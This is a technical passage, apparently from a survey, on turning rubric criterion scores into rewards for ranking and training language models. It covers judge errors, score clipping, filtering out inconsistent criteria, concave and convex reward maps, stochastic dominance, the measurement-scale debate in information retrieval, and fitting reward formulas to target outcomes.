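Fan and colleagues tested this on rankings of responses to the same prompt, using two datasets and two judges, Mistral-7B and the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The first dataset, PointRubric, comes from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It has six criteria and four responses per prompt, including one response designed to meet every criterion and one designed to score low. The main tests used its 417 training prompts. The second, RubricHub-6, has 565 prompts from *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of about 110,000 questions with rubrics. Each prompt has 16 criteria and six responses written by GPT-6 Astra.

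The reference ranking orders responses by the number of criteria they meet. Exact accuracy is the share of prompts for which the rewards put every pair of responses with different counts in the right order. Pairwise accuracy is the share of all such pairs in the right order, and top-1 accuracy is how often the response with the highest reward is among those that meet the most criteria. A tie in reward between two responses with different counts is an error for the exact and pairwise measures.

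Defining the correct ranking by counting criteria treats every criterion as equally important. If readers care more about the notice period than about tone, giving some criteria more influence could make a ranking better for them but worse on these metrics. The labels also depend on models, so a judge might do well partly because it shares the labeling model's mistakes. GPT-4o labeled PointRubric, and RubricHub-6 also relies on model review. A human audit of 100 responses found 90.9% agreement with GPT-4o's labels, weighted by the importance of the criteria. Xie and colleagues report that most disagreements concerned softer qualities such as completeness and clarity.

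On PointRubric, Mistral-7B's raw scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance term favored the better response and 86.44% when it favored the worse one. On RubricHub-6, the figures were 97.24% and 75.71%. The differences were smaller for Qwen3.6-27B, at 98.08% and 94.25% on PointRubric and 98.26% and 89.90% on RubricHub-6. Some difference is expected because a negative term reduces the better response's lead. These figures cover only the prompts where, for every criterion, some responses met it and others did not (303 of the 417 prompts in PointRubric and 121 of the 565 in RubricHub-6).

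### Why equalizing the gains backfires

An obvious remedy is to rescale each criterion so that responses that fail it average 0 and responses that meet it average 1:

$$g_k(D_k) = \frac{D_k - a_k}{\Delta_k}$$

This makes every gain 1 and the imbalance term zero. It requires the true labels, which a working scoring system would not have, but Fan and colleagues used them to see how much the remedy could help. They applied it both to raw scores and to scores converted into a probability of "yes" by the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-D})$. Exact accuracy fell in every case:

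| Judge and dataset | Raw, before | Raw, after | Sigmoid, before | Sigmoid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30% | 70.26% | 74.58% | 71.70% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87% | 12.39% | 13.45% | 12.57% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89% | 79.14% | 85.13% | 82.49% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99% | 21.95% | 36.11% | 30.62% |

They explain that dividing by a small gain enlarges that criterion's residuals. In the tenant rubric, suppose response $u$ meets only the word limit and response $v$ meets none of the criteria. $u$ receives the typical scores of 8 for length, −3 for content and −1 for tone. $v$ receives the typical −7 for length and −3 for content, but the judge misreads its tone and gives it 2.5 instead of −1. The raw scores average 1.33 for $u$ and −2.50 for $v$, so $u$ leads. After rescaling, $u$ scores 1, 0 and 0, while $v$ scores 0, 0 and 3.5/3,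 or 1.17. $v$ moves ahead because a single error on tone, which the judge scores hesitantly, now counts for more than meeting the word limit.

A small gain often means that the judge struggles to tell good responses from bad ones on that criterion, which is a reason to give it less influence. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) model yes-or-no verdicts, assuming that a response's chance of meeting each criterion rises with its overall quality. They prove that the weights that best detect small differences in quality are proportional to how steeply that chance rises, divided by the variance of the verdict. If criteria differ in difficulty or sharpness, no fixed set of weights is best at every level of quality.

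The experiment probably exaggerates how much equalizing lowers accuracy for raw scores. If all the responses to a prompt met a criterion, or none did, there was no gain to divide by, so Fan and colleagues left that criterion's scores unchanged. Its residuals stayed on the original scale, where typical gains for Mistral-7B are around 22, while the other criteria were rescaled to a gain of 1. This happened to at least one criterion on 114 PointRubric prompts and 444 RubricHub-6 prompts. Sigmoid scores already lie between 0 and 1, so the mismatch should matter much less for them, but equalizing still lowered their accuracy by 0.88 to 5.49 points.

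*GDPO* (2026), a method for training with several rewards, uses no labels and normalizes each reward within a group of responses before adding them. This preserves differences between combinations of rewards that the usual method, which adds the rewards before normalizing, would obscure. But it could amplify noise when a reward barely varies.

### Reshaping each criterion score before the sum

Another option is to limit how much any one score can contribute. Unlike a reward map, this changes each criterion score before the sum. Binary scoring and the sigmoid both do it by keeping every score between 0 and 1. Fan and colleagues propose a third method, Dual-Center Clipping, which sets its limits from the scores for each prompt:

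1. Pool the scores of all responses on all criteria and sort them.
2. Try every way of splitting the list into a low group and a high group. Choose the split that minimizes the total distance between the scores and the median of their own group.
3. Raise any score below the low group's median to that median, and lower any score above the high group's median to that one.
4. Average the resulting scores, with weights if there are any.

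If $i$ and $j$ are the only responses to the tenant's prompt, the best split puts −6, −3 and −1 in the low group and 2, 4 and 7 in the high group. The medians are −3 and 4. After clipping, $i$ has −3, 4 and 2, while $j$ has 4, −3 and −1. Response $i$ trailed 0 to 1 before clipping and leads 1 to 0 after it.

The comparison also included RLVR², which discards the size of the scores and uses only the order of the responses on each criterion. These are the exact accuracies with equal weights:

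| Method | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.30% | 14.87% | 84.89% | 36.99% |
| Binary | 31.41% | 2.30% | 62.83% | 17.17% |
| Sigmoid | 74.58% | 13.45% | 85.13% | 36.11% |
| RLVR² | 65.95% | 13.81% | 84.65% | 38.76% |
| Dual-Center Clipping | 77.22% | 16.11% | 85.37% | 42.12% |

Binary scoring would rank every pair correctly if the judge never made a mistake. Real judges do make mistakes, which can give two responses the same total, and six criteria allow only seven totals. These ties explain much of binary scoring's poor result. With Qwen3.6-27B on PointRubric, binary scoring had a top-1 accuracy of 95.04%, close to the 96.16% for raw scores, on a measure that gives partial credit for ties.

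The sigmoid breaks most of these ties but otherwise behaves much like binary scoring. Between 57% and 94% of its values were above 0.98 or below 0.02, depending on the judge and dataset. When the better response received fewer "yes" verdicts, the sigmoid ranked the pair correctly at most 15% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for clipping. Clipping also moves about half the scores to its limits, because the limits are medians, but it preserves the differences among the rest. Stretching the sigmoid so that fewer values fell near 0 or 1 brought its accuracy close to that of raw scores, but its accuracy remained below that of clipping in every setting.

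Across both judges and datasets, clipping ranked 1,007 of 1,964 groups of responses exactly right, against 961 for raw scores. Of the 46 additional groups, 29 came from one setting, Qwen3.6-27B on RubricHub-6. Capping only the high scores ranked 1,004 groups exactly right, so the lower limit added little. The position of the limits mattered more. Halving the distance between them cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on PointRubric from 77.22% to 49.40%. But the choice of judge had a larger effect than clipping. Switching from Mistral-7B to Qwen3.6-27B raised the accuracy of raw scores by 9.59 points on PointRubric and 22.12 points on RubricHub-6.

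Fan and colleagues then tried unequal weights on PointRubric's 521 test prompts. The official weights are 3 for mandatory criteria and 1 for the others. For this test, the reference ranking used the official weighted total instead of the number of criteria met. Even so, scoring with the official weights lowered exact accuracy in four of ten combinations of judge and method, raised it in four and left it unchanged in two. The declines were at most 0.96 points, or five prompts. A small network that learned weights from labeled rankings improved nine of the ten combinations. With Qwen3.6-27B and equal weights, raw scores reached 81.57% and clipping reached 81.00%, so clipping was not always best in this test.

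The differences were larger in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, and repeated each run with three random seeds. On WritingBench, where a separate model grades the writing, the untrained model scored 43.32. Training raised this to 45.83 with raw scores, 48.53 with the sigmoid and 52.24 with clipping. The sigmoid beat raw scores even though it had ranked responses less accurately in three of the four settings above, so accuracy on a fixed set of responses does not reliably predict how well a reward works in training. Fan and colleagues did not train with the upper limit alone, so it is unclear whether the lower limit helps in training.

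### Dropping criteria that the judge scores inconsistently

Clipping limits the effect of an extreme score but does not identify the criteria that a judge struggles to assess. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two judges' verdicts on reports from three research systems. The judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.477 for criteria with an importance weight of 1, 0.566 for a weight of 2 and 0.532 for a weight of 3.

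Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, measure consistency by asking the same judge the same question several times. Suppose half of 16 responses pass a criterion. The judge may have found a real difference between them, or it may be guessing, and one round of verdicts cannot show which. If $q$ is the probability that the judge passes a given response and $n$ is the number of verdicts per response, the reliability of the average verdict is

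$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]/n}$$

$\rho$ is 1 if the judge always passes eight responses and always fails the other eight, and 0 if it passes every response half the time. RAR² uses five verdicts per response to estimate the probability that $\rho$ is at least 0.5. If that probability is below 0.55, RAR² drops the criterion from the reward for that prompt, and the remaining criteria keep their set weights. It never drops criteria with a positive or negative weight of magnitude 8 or more, or those with too little evidence against them.

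Qwen3-4B averaged 33.71% on five test sets after training with this reward, compared with 30.62% when all criteria counted. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the averages were 47.51% and 43.85%. Both rewards averaged five verdicts per criterion, so extra judging does not explain the gain. Having fewer criteria does not explain it either, because dropping the same share at random gave worse results than keeping them all. But raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.70 removed about 26% of the criteria on HealthBench, and the 4B model's score there fell from 49.71% to 44.62%, below the 46.23% it reached with no filtering.

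The same model judged the responses in training and in these tests, which could favor a method that adapts to that judge's scoring tendencies. Yin and colleagues therefore also asked experts to compare answers from the two 4B models without knowing which model wrote each answer. The experts preferred the filtered version on 72 of 100 HealthBench questions and the unfiltered version on 9. On PRBench, they preferred the filtered version on 79 of 100 questions and the unfiltered version on 18.

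A judge can also be consistent but wrong. When Yin and colleagues made the judge always choose its most likely output, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15% on both benchmarks. RAR² would keep a criterion that the judge misreads the same way every time, as long as the resulting scores differ between some responses.

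## Smooth and sharpened reward maps

Once a rule has combined a response's criterion scores into one number, the choice of reward map determines how much a gain from 0.3 to 0.4 is worth compared with a gain from 0.9 to 1.0.

### Powers, logistic curves and pass marks

Let $s$ be a response's combined score, between 0 and 1. The simplest maps are powers, $g(s) = s^p$. An exponent of 1 leaves the score unchanged. With an exponent of 0.5 (the square root), a gain from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.32 to the reward and a gain from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.05. With an exponent of 2, the same gains add 0.01 and 0.19.

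Raising scores to a power only works if they are zero or higher. HealthBench gives some responses negative scores, and squaring −0.4 gives 0.16, which is more than an empty response would earn. A developer would have to clip or rescale those scores first, and that step alone can change the order of two systems, as in the tenancy example.

Logistic curves have two settings, a center $c$ and a steepness $k$:

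$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(s-c)}}$$

The curve rises fastest at the center, where the reward is 0.5. If $k$ is small, the curve is nearly a straight line over the range of possible scores. As $k$ grows, the rise narrows until the curve works almost like a pass mark, which gives 1 to every score of at least $c$ and 0 to the rest.

The square root and gentle logistic curves are smooth maps. High powers, steep logistic curves and pass marks are sharpened ones, though the boundary between the two kinds is not exact. None of these maps can rank a lower-scoring response above a higher-scoring one, but a pass mark can tie them. For example, a pass mark of 0.5 gives the same reward to responses that score 0.55 and 0.95.

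### How a map reorders systems

System A scores 0.7 on every prompt. System B scores 1.0 on half the prompts and 0.3 on the other half. These are their average rewards:

| Reward map | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.837 | 0.774 | A |
| Plain score | 0.700 | 0.650 | A |
| Square | 0.490 | 0.545 | B |
| Logistic, center 0.5, steepness 10 | 0.881 | 0.556 | A |
| Logistic, center 0.9, steepness 10 | 0.119 | 0.367 | B |
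| Pass mark 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | A |
| Pass mark 0.9 | 0.000 | 0.500 | B |

On the plain scale, B's perfect responses score 0.30 higher than A's responses, and its poor ones score 0.40 lower. Taking the square root changes these margins to 0.16 and 0.29, so B falls further behind. Squaring changes them to 0.51 and 0.40, which puts B ahead.

This happens because the average of a curved function is not the function of the average. If a map is concave, meaning that its slope falls as the score rises, the average reward is at most the reward of the average score. If it is convex, with a rising slope, the average reward is at least that much. For the square, the difference is exactly the variance:

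$$\text{mean of } s^2 = (\text{mean of } s)^2 + \text{variance of } s$$

A gets 0.49 from its mean and nothing from its variance. B gets 0.4225 from its mean and 0.1225 from its variance.

B earns the same average reward as a constant score of 0.60 under the square root, 0.65 under the plain mean and 0.74 under the square. This constant score is the power mean from the comparison of aggregation rules, taken over prompts instead of criteria. B overtakes A's 0.7 when the exponent reaches about 1.53.

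The results at different pass marks show that sharpening can favor either the steadier or the more erratic system. A logistic curve is convex below its center and concave above it, so the location of the steep part matters as much as the steepness. With the center at 0.5, A leads at every steepness. With the center at 0.9, A leads 0.401 to 0.391 at a steepness of 2, but B leads 0.358 to 0.354 at a steepness of 3. A pass mark of 0.3 or lower ties the two systems because every response passes.

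### Stochastic dominance

A developer who has not chosen a map can check whether the choice matters for a given pair of systems. Economists have two conditions for comparing gambles when they do not know exactly how someone values money, and both apply here with scores in place of payoffs. Suppose each system answers $n$ prompts, and sort each system's scores from lowest to highest, $a_1 \le \dots \le a_n$ for one and $b_1 \le \dots \le b_n$ for the other.

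The first system has first-order stochastic dominance over the second if $a_k \ge b_k$ for every $k$. This means its worst score is at least as high as the other's worst, its second worst is at least as high as the other's second worst, and so on. Its average reward is then at least as high under every increasing map $g$, including pass marks. This follows because $g(a_k) \ge g(b_k)$ for every $k$, and averaging these inequalities gives the result.

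The converse also holds. If $a_k < b_k$ for some $k$, then with a pass mark of $b_k$, at least $n-k+1$ of the second system's responses pass and at most $n-k$ of the first system's do, so the second system leads.

A system can satisfy this condition and still lose on some prompts because, as with equally weighted criteria, only the sorted scores matter.

Second-order stochastic dominance compares running totals of the sorted scores:

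$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i \ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i \quad \text{for every } k$$

It guarantees at least as high an average reward under every map that is both increasing and concave. That includes the square root, the plain score and any cap, which counts all scores above some level as equal to that level. The proof has three steps:

1. Drop the positions where $a_i = b_i$, since they add nothing to the difference in reward, and renumber the rest from 1 to $n$. Let $d_i = a_i - b_i$, and let $D_k = d_1 + \dots + d_k$, which is never negative.
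2. Let $m_i$ be the average slope of $g$ between $a_i$ and $b_i$, so that $g(a_i) - g(b_i) = m_i d_i$. Because $g$ is increasing, no $m_i$ is negative. Because $g$ is concave and both lists rise, $m_i$ never increases with $i$.
3. Rearranging the sum gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i d_i = m_n D_n + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} (m_k - m_{k+1})\, D_k \ \ge\ 0$$

Every term on the right is zero or positive, which completes the proof. The condition is also necessary, because if the running totals fail it at some $k$, a cap at $b_k$ puts the second system ahead.

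Two prompts are enough to represent A and B, with sorted scores (0.7, 0.7) and (0.3, 1.0). A has the higher worst score and B the higher best score, so neither has first-order dominance and each leads under some increasing map. The running totals are 0.7 and 1.4 for A, against 0.3 and 1.3 for B. A therefore has second-order dominance and leads under every strictly increasing concave map, including the square root and the plain mean. Second-order dominance doesn't determine which model leads under the square, which is convex, or under pass marks. A logistic curve is concave only from its center up, so the result covers it only if the center is at or below B's lowest score, 0.3.

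If B scored 0.4 instead of 0.3 on its bad prompts, both means would be 0.7. A would then rank higher under every strictly concave map, and B would rank higher under every strictly convex one.

First-order dominance often leaves systems unranked. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) found that, in one comparison of machine-learning classifiers, first-order dominance ordered only two pairs, both involving the same weak classifier. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) had a similar problem in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, where they scored language models on 5,000 samples by combining eight automatic metrics. Comparing the sorted scores did not give a clear order, but comparing their running totals did. Flan-T5 came close to last under the dominance rankings and sixth under mean win rate, a common measure that counts how often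 a model beats the others but not by how much.

For pairs that neither condition settles exactly, Nitsure and colleagues compute a violation ratio. A system's first-order ratio is the share of the squared gaps between the sorted scores that comes from positions where the other system is ahead. It is 0.09/(0.16 + 0.09), or 0.36, for A and 0.64 for B, so A ranks first. Unlike first-order dominance, the ratio depends on the scale of the scores. If we square all the scores beforehand, A's ratio rises to 0.62 and B ranks first. Ranking by violation ratio therefore requires an assumption about how much the gaps between scores are worth.

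Nitsure and colleagues also warn against the common practice of penalizing erratic systems by subtracting the standard deviation from the mean. For example, one system might always score 0.5, while another scores 0.5 on 90% of prompts and 1.0 on the rest. The second system never does worse, but its mean is 0.55 and its standard deviation is 0.15, so it gets 0.40 and ranks below the first system, which gets 0.50. Subtracting only the average shortfall below the mean avoids this, giving the second system 0.505.

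### Judge errors under a strict pass mark

All-or-nothing scoring sets the pass mark at 100% of the criteria. This magnifies judge errors, because one wrong verdict is enough to fail a perfect response.

If a rubric has $m$ criteria and the judge independently gets each verdict wrong with probability $e$, a flawless response passes every criterion with probability $(1-e)^m$. With 20 criteria, raising the error rate from 2% to 5% lowers this pass rate by 31 points, from 67% to 36%, while the average share of criteria marked as met falls only from 0.98 to 0.95.

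Errors in the other direction do little to compensate. A response that truly fails one criterion passes only if the judge gets that verdict wrong and the other 19 right. This happens 1.4% of the time at the lower error rate and 1.9% at the higher one.

If a judge makes errors at the same rate on every system, all pass rates fall, but the ranking may not change. The ranking is at greater risk when the judge makes more mistakes on one system's responses, perhaps because it has trouble with that system's style. Suppose each prompt has 20 criteria. System P meets all of them on every prompt, while system Q meets all of them on 60% of prompts and fails half of them on the rest. The judge's error rate per criterion is 5% on P and 2% on Q. P then leads by mean score, 0.95 to 0.79, but Q leads under all-or-nothing scoring, 40% to 36%.

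Some evidence suggests that judges treat systems differently. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) graded AI agents' data analyses with rubrics and, separately, with automatic checks of the final answer. Among runs on the same task with the same result, rubric scores still differed substantially between models. This does not prove bias, because some of the gap may reflect real differences in the quality of the work leading up to the answer.

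The effect grows quickly with rubric length. Rao and Callison-Burch describe 65 research questions with rubrics of 6 to 21 yes-or-no criteria. At a 5% error rate per criterion, a flawless response would pass every criterion 74% of the time on the shortest rubric and 34% on the longest. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) uses rubrics of 16 to 77 criteria and averages weighted scores. If it used all-or-nothing scoring instead, a flawless answer would pass the longest rubric 2% of the time at the same error rate.

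These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge misreads a whole response, it can score several criteria wrong at once, and the pass rate falls less for the same average error rate. Such clustered errors may well be common when the judge scores all the criteria in a single request, as in the *LLM Council* evaluation.

Lowering the pass threshold slightly lets many more flawless responses pass. If a response needs to meet only 18 of the 20 criteria, a flawless one passes 99% of the time when the error rate per criterion is 2%, and 92% of the time when it is 5%. However, responses with one or two real failures also pass, which may be unacceptable if any of the criteria concerns safety.

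Judge error also affects smooth maps. Squaring a response's score adds the variance of any random noise in that score to the expected reward, even if the noise averages zero, so a system that the judge grades erratically gets a small bonus.

### The dispute over averaging

The plain mean is also a choice of reward map, because it treats equal differences in score as equally valuable. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have argued about when such an average is justified.

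Their dispute uses terms from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who classified measurement scales in 1946. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values is meaningful, so any increasing transformation gives an equally good scale. On an interval scale, the differences between values are also meaningful, so we may change only the unit and the zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, call a statement meaningful if no permitted transformation of the scale changes whether it is true. In their example, the mean of five temperatures in Paris is lower than the mean in Rome in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The geometric mean is higher in Paris in Celsius but lower in Fahrenheit, so comparing geometric means of temperatures is not meaningful. By the same test, "A has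 a higher mean than B" is meaningful if rubric scores form an interval scale. It is not meaningful if they are only ordinal, because squaring the scores is then permitted and can reverse the order of the means.

The argument centers on reciprocal rank, a standard measure of search quality. A results page scores 1 if its first relevant result is at the top, 1/2 if it is in second place, 1/3 if it is in third, and 0 if no result is relevant. Ferrante and colleagues argue that researchers should not average these scores because they are not equally spaced, as an interval scale requires. They propose "intervalization", which means listing every score a page could get, sorting the list and spacing the values evenly. For pages with three results, the possible scores 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

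This remedy, intervalization, is itself an increasing reward map, and it can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose one search engine puts a relevant result first on three out of five queries and finds nothing relevant on the other two, while a second engine always has its first relevant result in second place. The first engine has the higher average reciprocal rank, 0.60 to 0.50, but after intervalization the second leads, 0.67 to 0.60.

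*Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (Moffat, 2022) argues that reciprocal rank scores can be averaged even though the steps between them are unequal. It compares results pages to professors, whose salaries can be averaged although their academic ranks cannot. If four ranks pay \$700, \$750, \$850 and \$1,000 a week, the average salary is still meaningful despite the unequal steps. Likewise, if users find a relevant result in first place twice as valuable as one in second, reciprocal rank measures that value, and a critic has to show that users feel otherwise. If places were evenly spaced in value, moving the first relevant result from place 1 to place 2 would hurt users as much as moving it from 99 to 100, which is hard to believe.

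Ferrante and colleagues reply that a good reason for choosing the numbers does not make them an interval scale. In the formal theory, equal spacing follows from an axiom about the things being measured, and the salaries do not satisfy it. Ferrante and colleagues add that meaningfulness is a technical property of statements and does not depend on whether the numbers seem sensible. They say intervalization keeps the order that a measure gives to results pages and makes comparisons of means legitimate.

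In his rejoinder, *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, Moffat (2023) argues that the marks on a ruler must be evenly spaced, but the objects it measures can be any length. He points out that the stricter view has an odd consequence: if the university introduced bonuses that made every multiple of \$50 from \$700 to \$1,000 a possible salary, the same eight paychecks would become fit to average, even if nobody received a bonus. He also accepts that conclusions depend on the mapping from pages to numbers. He thinks no method can remove this dependence, because different mappings measure different things.

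The disagreement has had practical effects. Moffat reports that the organizers of a 2023 information retrieval conference sent reviewers guidelines that questioned averages of reciprocal rank. *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* (2023) takes the strict side and rejects means of average precision, another widely used measure.

Moffat has the better argument on equal spacing, at least for ranking AI systems. A rubric with 20 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria produces evenly spaced scores, so it passes the spacing test. But the twentieth criterion may not be worth as much to a user as the first, and a user who values them differently could rank A and B in the opposite order. The concern about invariance is harder to dismiss. If a developer cannot say why a step from 0.3 to 0.4 should count as much as a step from 0.9 to 1.0, a lead that disappears under another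 reasonable map does not show that one system is better.

Ferrante and colleagues also object to search measures that divide by the number of relevant documents for a query. They argue that this gives every query a different scale, so averaging across queries is like mixing lengths with weights. The objection applies almost unchanged to HealthBench and PRBench, which divide by the positive points available on each prompt. Moffat's general answer is that all the scores are points on one number line. For rubrics, that answer depends on half the available points on one prompt being worth as much as half on another, an assumption the benchmark's designers would have to defend.

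The debate has now reached AI leaderboards. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that treating a judge's ordinal ratings as an interval scale can reverse estimated effects, and that collecting more data does not fix the error. It recommends the many-facet Rasch model, which describes the odds that a judge gives a rating of $k$ instead of the next lower one:

$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

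Here $\theta$ is the system's ability, $\delta$ the item's difficulty and $\alpha$ the judge's severity. The thresholds $\tau_k$ set how hard it is to move up to each rating from the one below, and they need not be evenly spaced. The model also corrects for a lenient judge who graded only some of the systems. But ability here means a tendency to get high ratings, so the model does not measure how much more a user gains from a rating of 5 than from a 4.

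In Moffat's example of conference reviewing, organizers turn verdicts such as "weak accept" into numbers, and their choice of numbers could change which papers they accept. He considers averaging the numbers defensible if the organizers fix them before seeing the outcomes and can give reasons for them. Developers could sensibly follow the same rule when choosing reward maps.

### Partial progress or finished work

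A smooth map is easiest to justify when a person will read the response and build on it. For example, a draft lease letter that omits one useful suggestion still saves the tenant time. A concave map, such as the square root, is appropriate if the first few things a response gets right matter most, or if very bad responses do serious harm. In either case, A's consistency should count in its favor.

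Smooth maps also keep more information. *scBench-Long* (2026), a benchmark of long analyses of single-cell data, ran agents 1,068 times and judged each run by its final answer and by a rubric. 125 runs, or 11.7%, reached a correct final answer, while all but two earned some rubric credit. Pass-fail scoring cannot separate a run that nearly succeeded from one that went wrong at the start. Losing this information can matter even more in training, where the algorithm learns from differences in reward.

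A sharpened map makes more sense when incomplete work is useless, as when software will act on a response without anyone checking it. In an intermediate case, an editor would rather start again than repair a draft that scores below some level $c$, and values a better draft by how far it exceeds $c$. The reward is then $\max(0, s - c)$, which is convex. With $c$ at 0.6, A gets a reward of 0.10 and B gets 0.20. The two tie when $c$ is 0.4, and A leads when $c$ is lower. An editor who knows which drafts are worth repairing can therefore choose between the systems without picking an exponent.

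B's uneven results are also more useful to someone who can predict them. A user who knows which prompts B handles well could send those to B and the others to A, for an average of 0.85. Neither system's own average shows this benefit, whichever map is used.

A sharpened rubric score still does not measure whether the work was finished. The two are related in *scBench-Long*, where runs with correct final answers averaged 75.9% on the rubric, against 58.7% for the others. Yet a pass mark that accepted only the top tenth of rubric scores would have included just 47 of the 106 successful runs. The better agent program for the model Opus 4.8 also depended on the measure, as its average rubric score was slightly higher with PI and its success rate was higher with Claude Code. In the spatial biology benchmark, the same kind of pass mark would have accepted mostly failed runs, since only 34.2% of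 those in the top tenth had correct final answers.

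## Fitting a formula over rubric scores to a target reward

Developers usually set weights and reward maps by judgment. If they can observe the outcome they care about, such as an expert's preference or whether an agent finished its task, they can instead use it as the target reward and look for the formula that best predicts it from the criterion scores.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward for refusals in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They broke a safety policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a response uses judgmental language, and wrote rules that rank responses by which propositions are true. In a simplified rule for requests that a model should refuse, a short apology with a statement of inability earns 7 points and loses 1 for each undesirable quality, while a response with disallowed content gets 1. They then fitted a reward function over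 the propositions to match these rankings and used it alongside a separate reward for helpfulness.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the target and measure it for a sample of responses.
2. Choose a class of formulas to search, such as all weighted sums.
3. Choose a loss, which measures how far a formula's output is from the target, and find the formula in the class with the smallest loss.
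4. Test that formula on responses that played no part in the fit. They should come from other prompts, because responses to the same prompt resemble each other. If the formula will later rank new systems, some should come from other systems too.

Mu and colleagues run these steps as two loops. They fit the weights in the inner loop. In the outer loop, they check how well the total reward works and, if necessary, change the setup, including the class of formulas.

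### What each class can express

The rubric-linear class contains every formula that is a constant plus a weighted sum of the criterion scores:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Larger classes can express more but have more numbers to estimate. These are the counts for a rubric with 20 yes-or-no criteria:

| Class | What it can express | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Every criterion adds the same amount | 0 |
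| Rubric-linear | Each criterion adds its own amount | 21 |
| A curve per criterion | Steps on one criterion's scale can differ in value | 21 |
| Pairwise interactions | A criterion's value can depend on one other criterion | 211 |
| Trees and small networks | Interactions among several criteria | Depends on size |
| One value per verdict pattern | Any target that depends only on the verdicts | 1,048,576 |
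| Item response model | How much each verdict reveals about overall quality | 40 |

Fitting a separate curve for each criterion adds nothing to a weighted sum when each criterion has only two possible scores, because a straight line can pass through any two points. Curves help only with graded scores, and on a five-point scale there would be 81 numbers to fit. Unlike the other formulas, the item response model is one that developers usually fit to the verdicts themselves, with no outside target.

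Weights can also vary with the prompt. In a 2024 mixture-of-experts reward model by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, a small gating network sets the weights on separate quality scores based on the prompt. The reward for any one prompt is a weighted sum of these scores, but no single set of weights describes the whole model.

All of these counts depend on the same criteria recurring across prompts. When every prompt has its own rubric, a developer may see only a handful of responses per criterion, which is too few to estimate even one weight. To deal with this, *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) pools criteria that play the same role, grouping them partly by severity, from "nice-to-have" to "contraindication". During training, a group's weight rises if the model fails that group's criteria more often than average, within limits that stop a nice-to-have from outweighing a must-have.

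### A target that requires both criteria

Suppose an agent handles refunds, and the rubric asks whether it verified the customer's identity ($x_1$) and whether it refunded the right amount ($x_2$). The target pays 1 if both hold and 0 otherwise. If the four verdict patterns are equally common, the target's average is 1/4. The least-squares weight on each criterion is its covariance with the target divided by its own variance:

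$$w_i = \frac{1/4 - 1/2 \cdot 1/4}{1/4} = \frac12$$

The constant that makes the averages agree is −0.25, so the best linear fit is $-0.25 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$.

| Verdicts | Target | Linear fit | Refit on P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Identity only | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Amount only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The linear fit is off by 0.25 on every pattern, so its mean squared error is 1/16. The target's variance is 3/16, so the fit explains two thirds of it, which many developers would consider good enough.

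But the fit can rank systems in the wrong order. System P always verifies identity but never refunds the right amount. System Q does both on 40% of prompts and neither on the rest. The linear fit gives P 0.25 and Q 0.15 (0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25), while the target gives P 0 and Q 0.40.

Refitting on P's and Q's own responses removes the error. Only three of the four patterns occur in their data, and a formula with three adjustable numbers can match all three exactly. The refitted formula is $x_2$, which scores P at 0 and Q at 0.40. Testing it on more responses from P and Q would not reveal any problem. But it would give 1.00 to another system that refunds the right amount without ever checking who is asking, ranking that system above both P and Q although its target reward is 0.

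A more flexible class of formulas would not prevent this. The interaction $x_1x_2$ is the right formula, but it equals $x_2$ on all of P's and Q's responses, so their data cannot distinguish the two. That would require responses that meet the second criterion but not the first.

The linear fit gets worse as the target requires more criteria. Suppose the target is 1 if all $n$ criteria hold and 0 otherwise, and each criterion holds half the time, independently of the others. The target's average is then $p = 2^{-n}$.

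1. The covariance between the target and any one criterion is $p - p/2 = p/2$. Dividing by the criterion's variance of 1/4 gives a weight of $2p$.
2. Each criterion contributes $(2p)^2 \times 1/4 = p^2$ to the variance of the fit. Because the criteria are independent, the total is $np^2$.
3. The target's own variance is $p(1-p)$, so the explained share is

$$\frac{np^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{np}{1-p} = \frac{n}{2^n - 1}$$

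This share is 67% for two criteria, 43% for three and 16% for five. Adding all pairwise interactions at $n=5$ raises it only to 15/31, or 48%. Yet a pass mark on the number of criteria met reproduces the target exactly and requires fitting only one number. So a larger class of formulas is not always a better use of data than a small one with the right shape.

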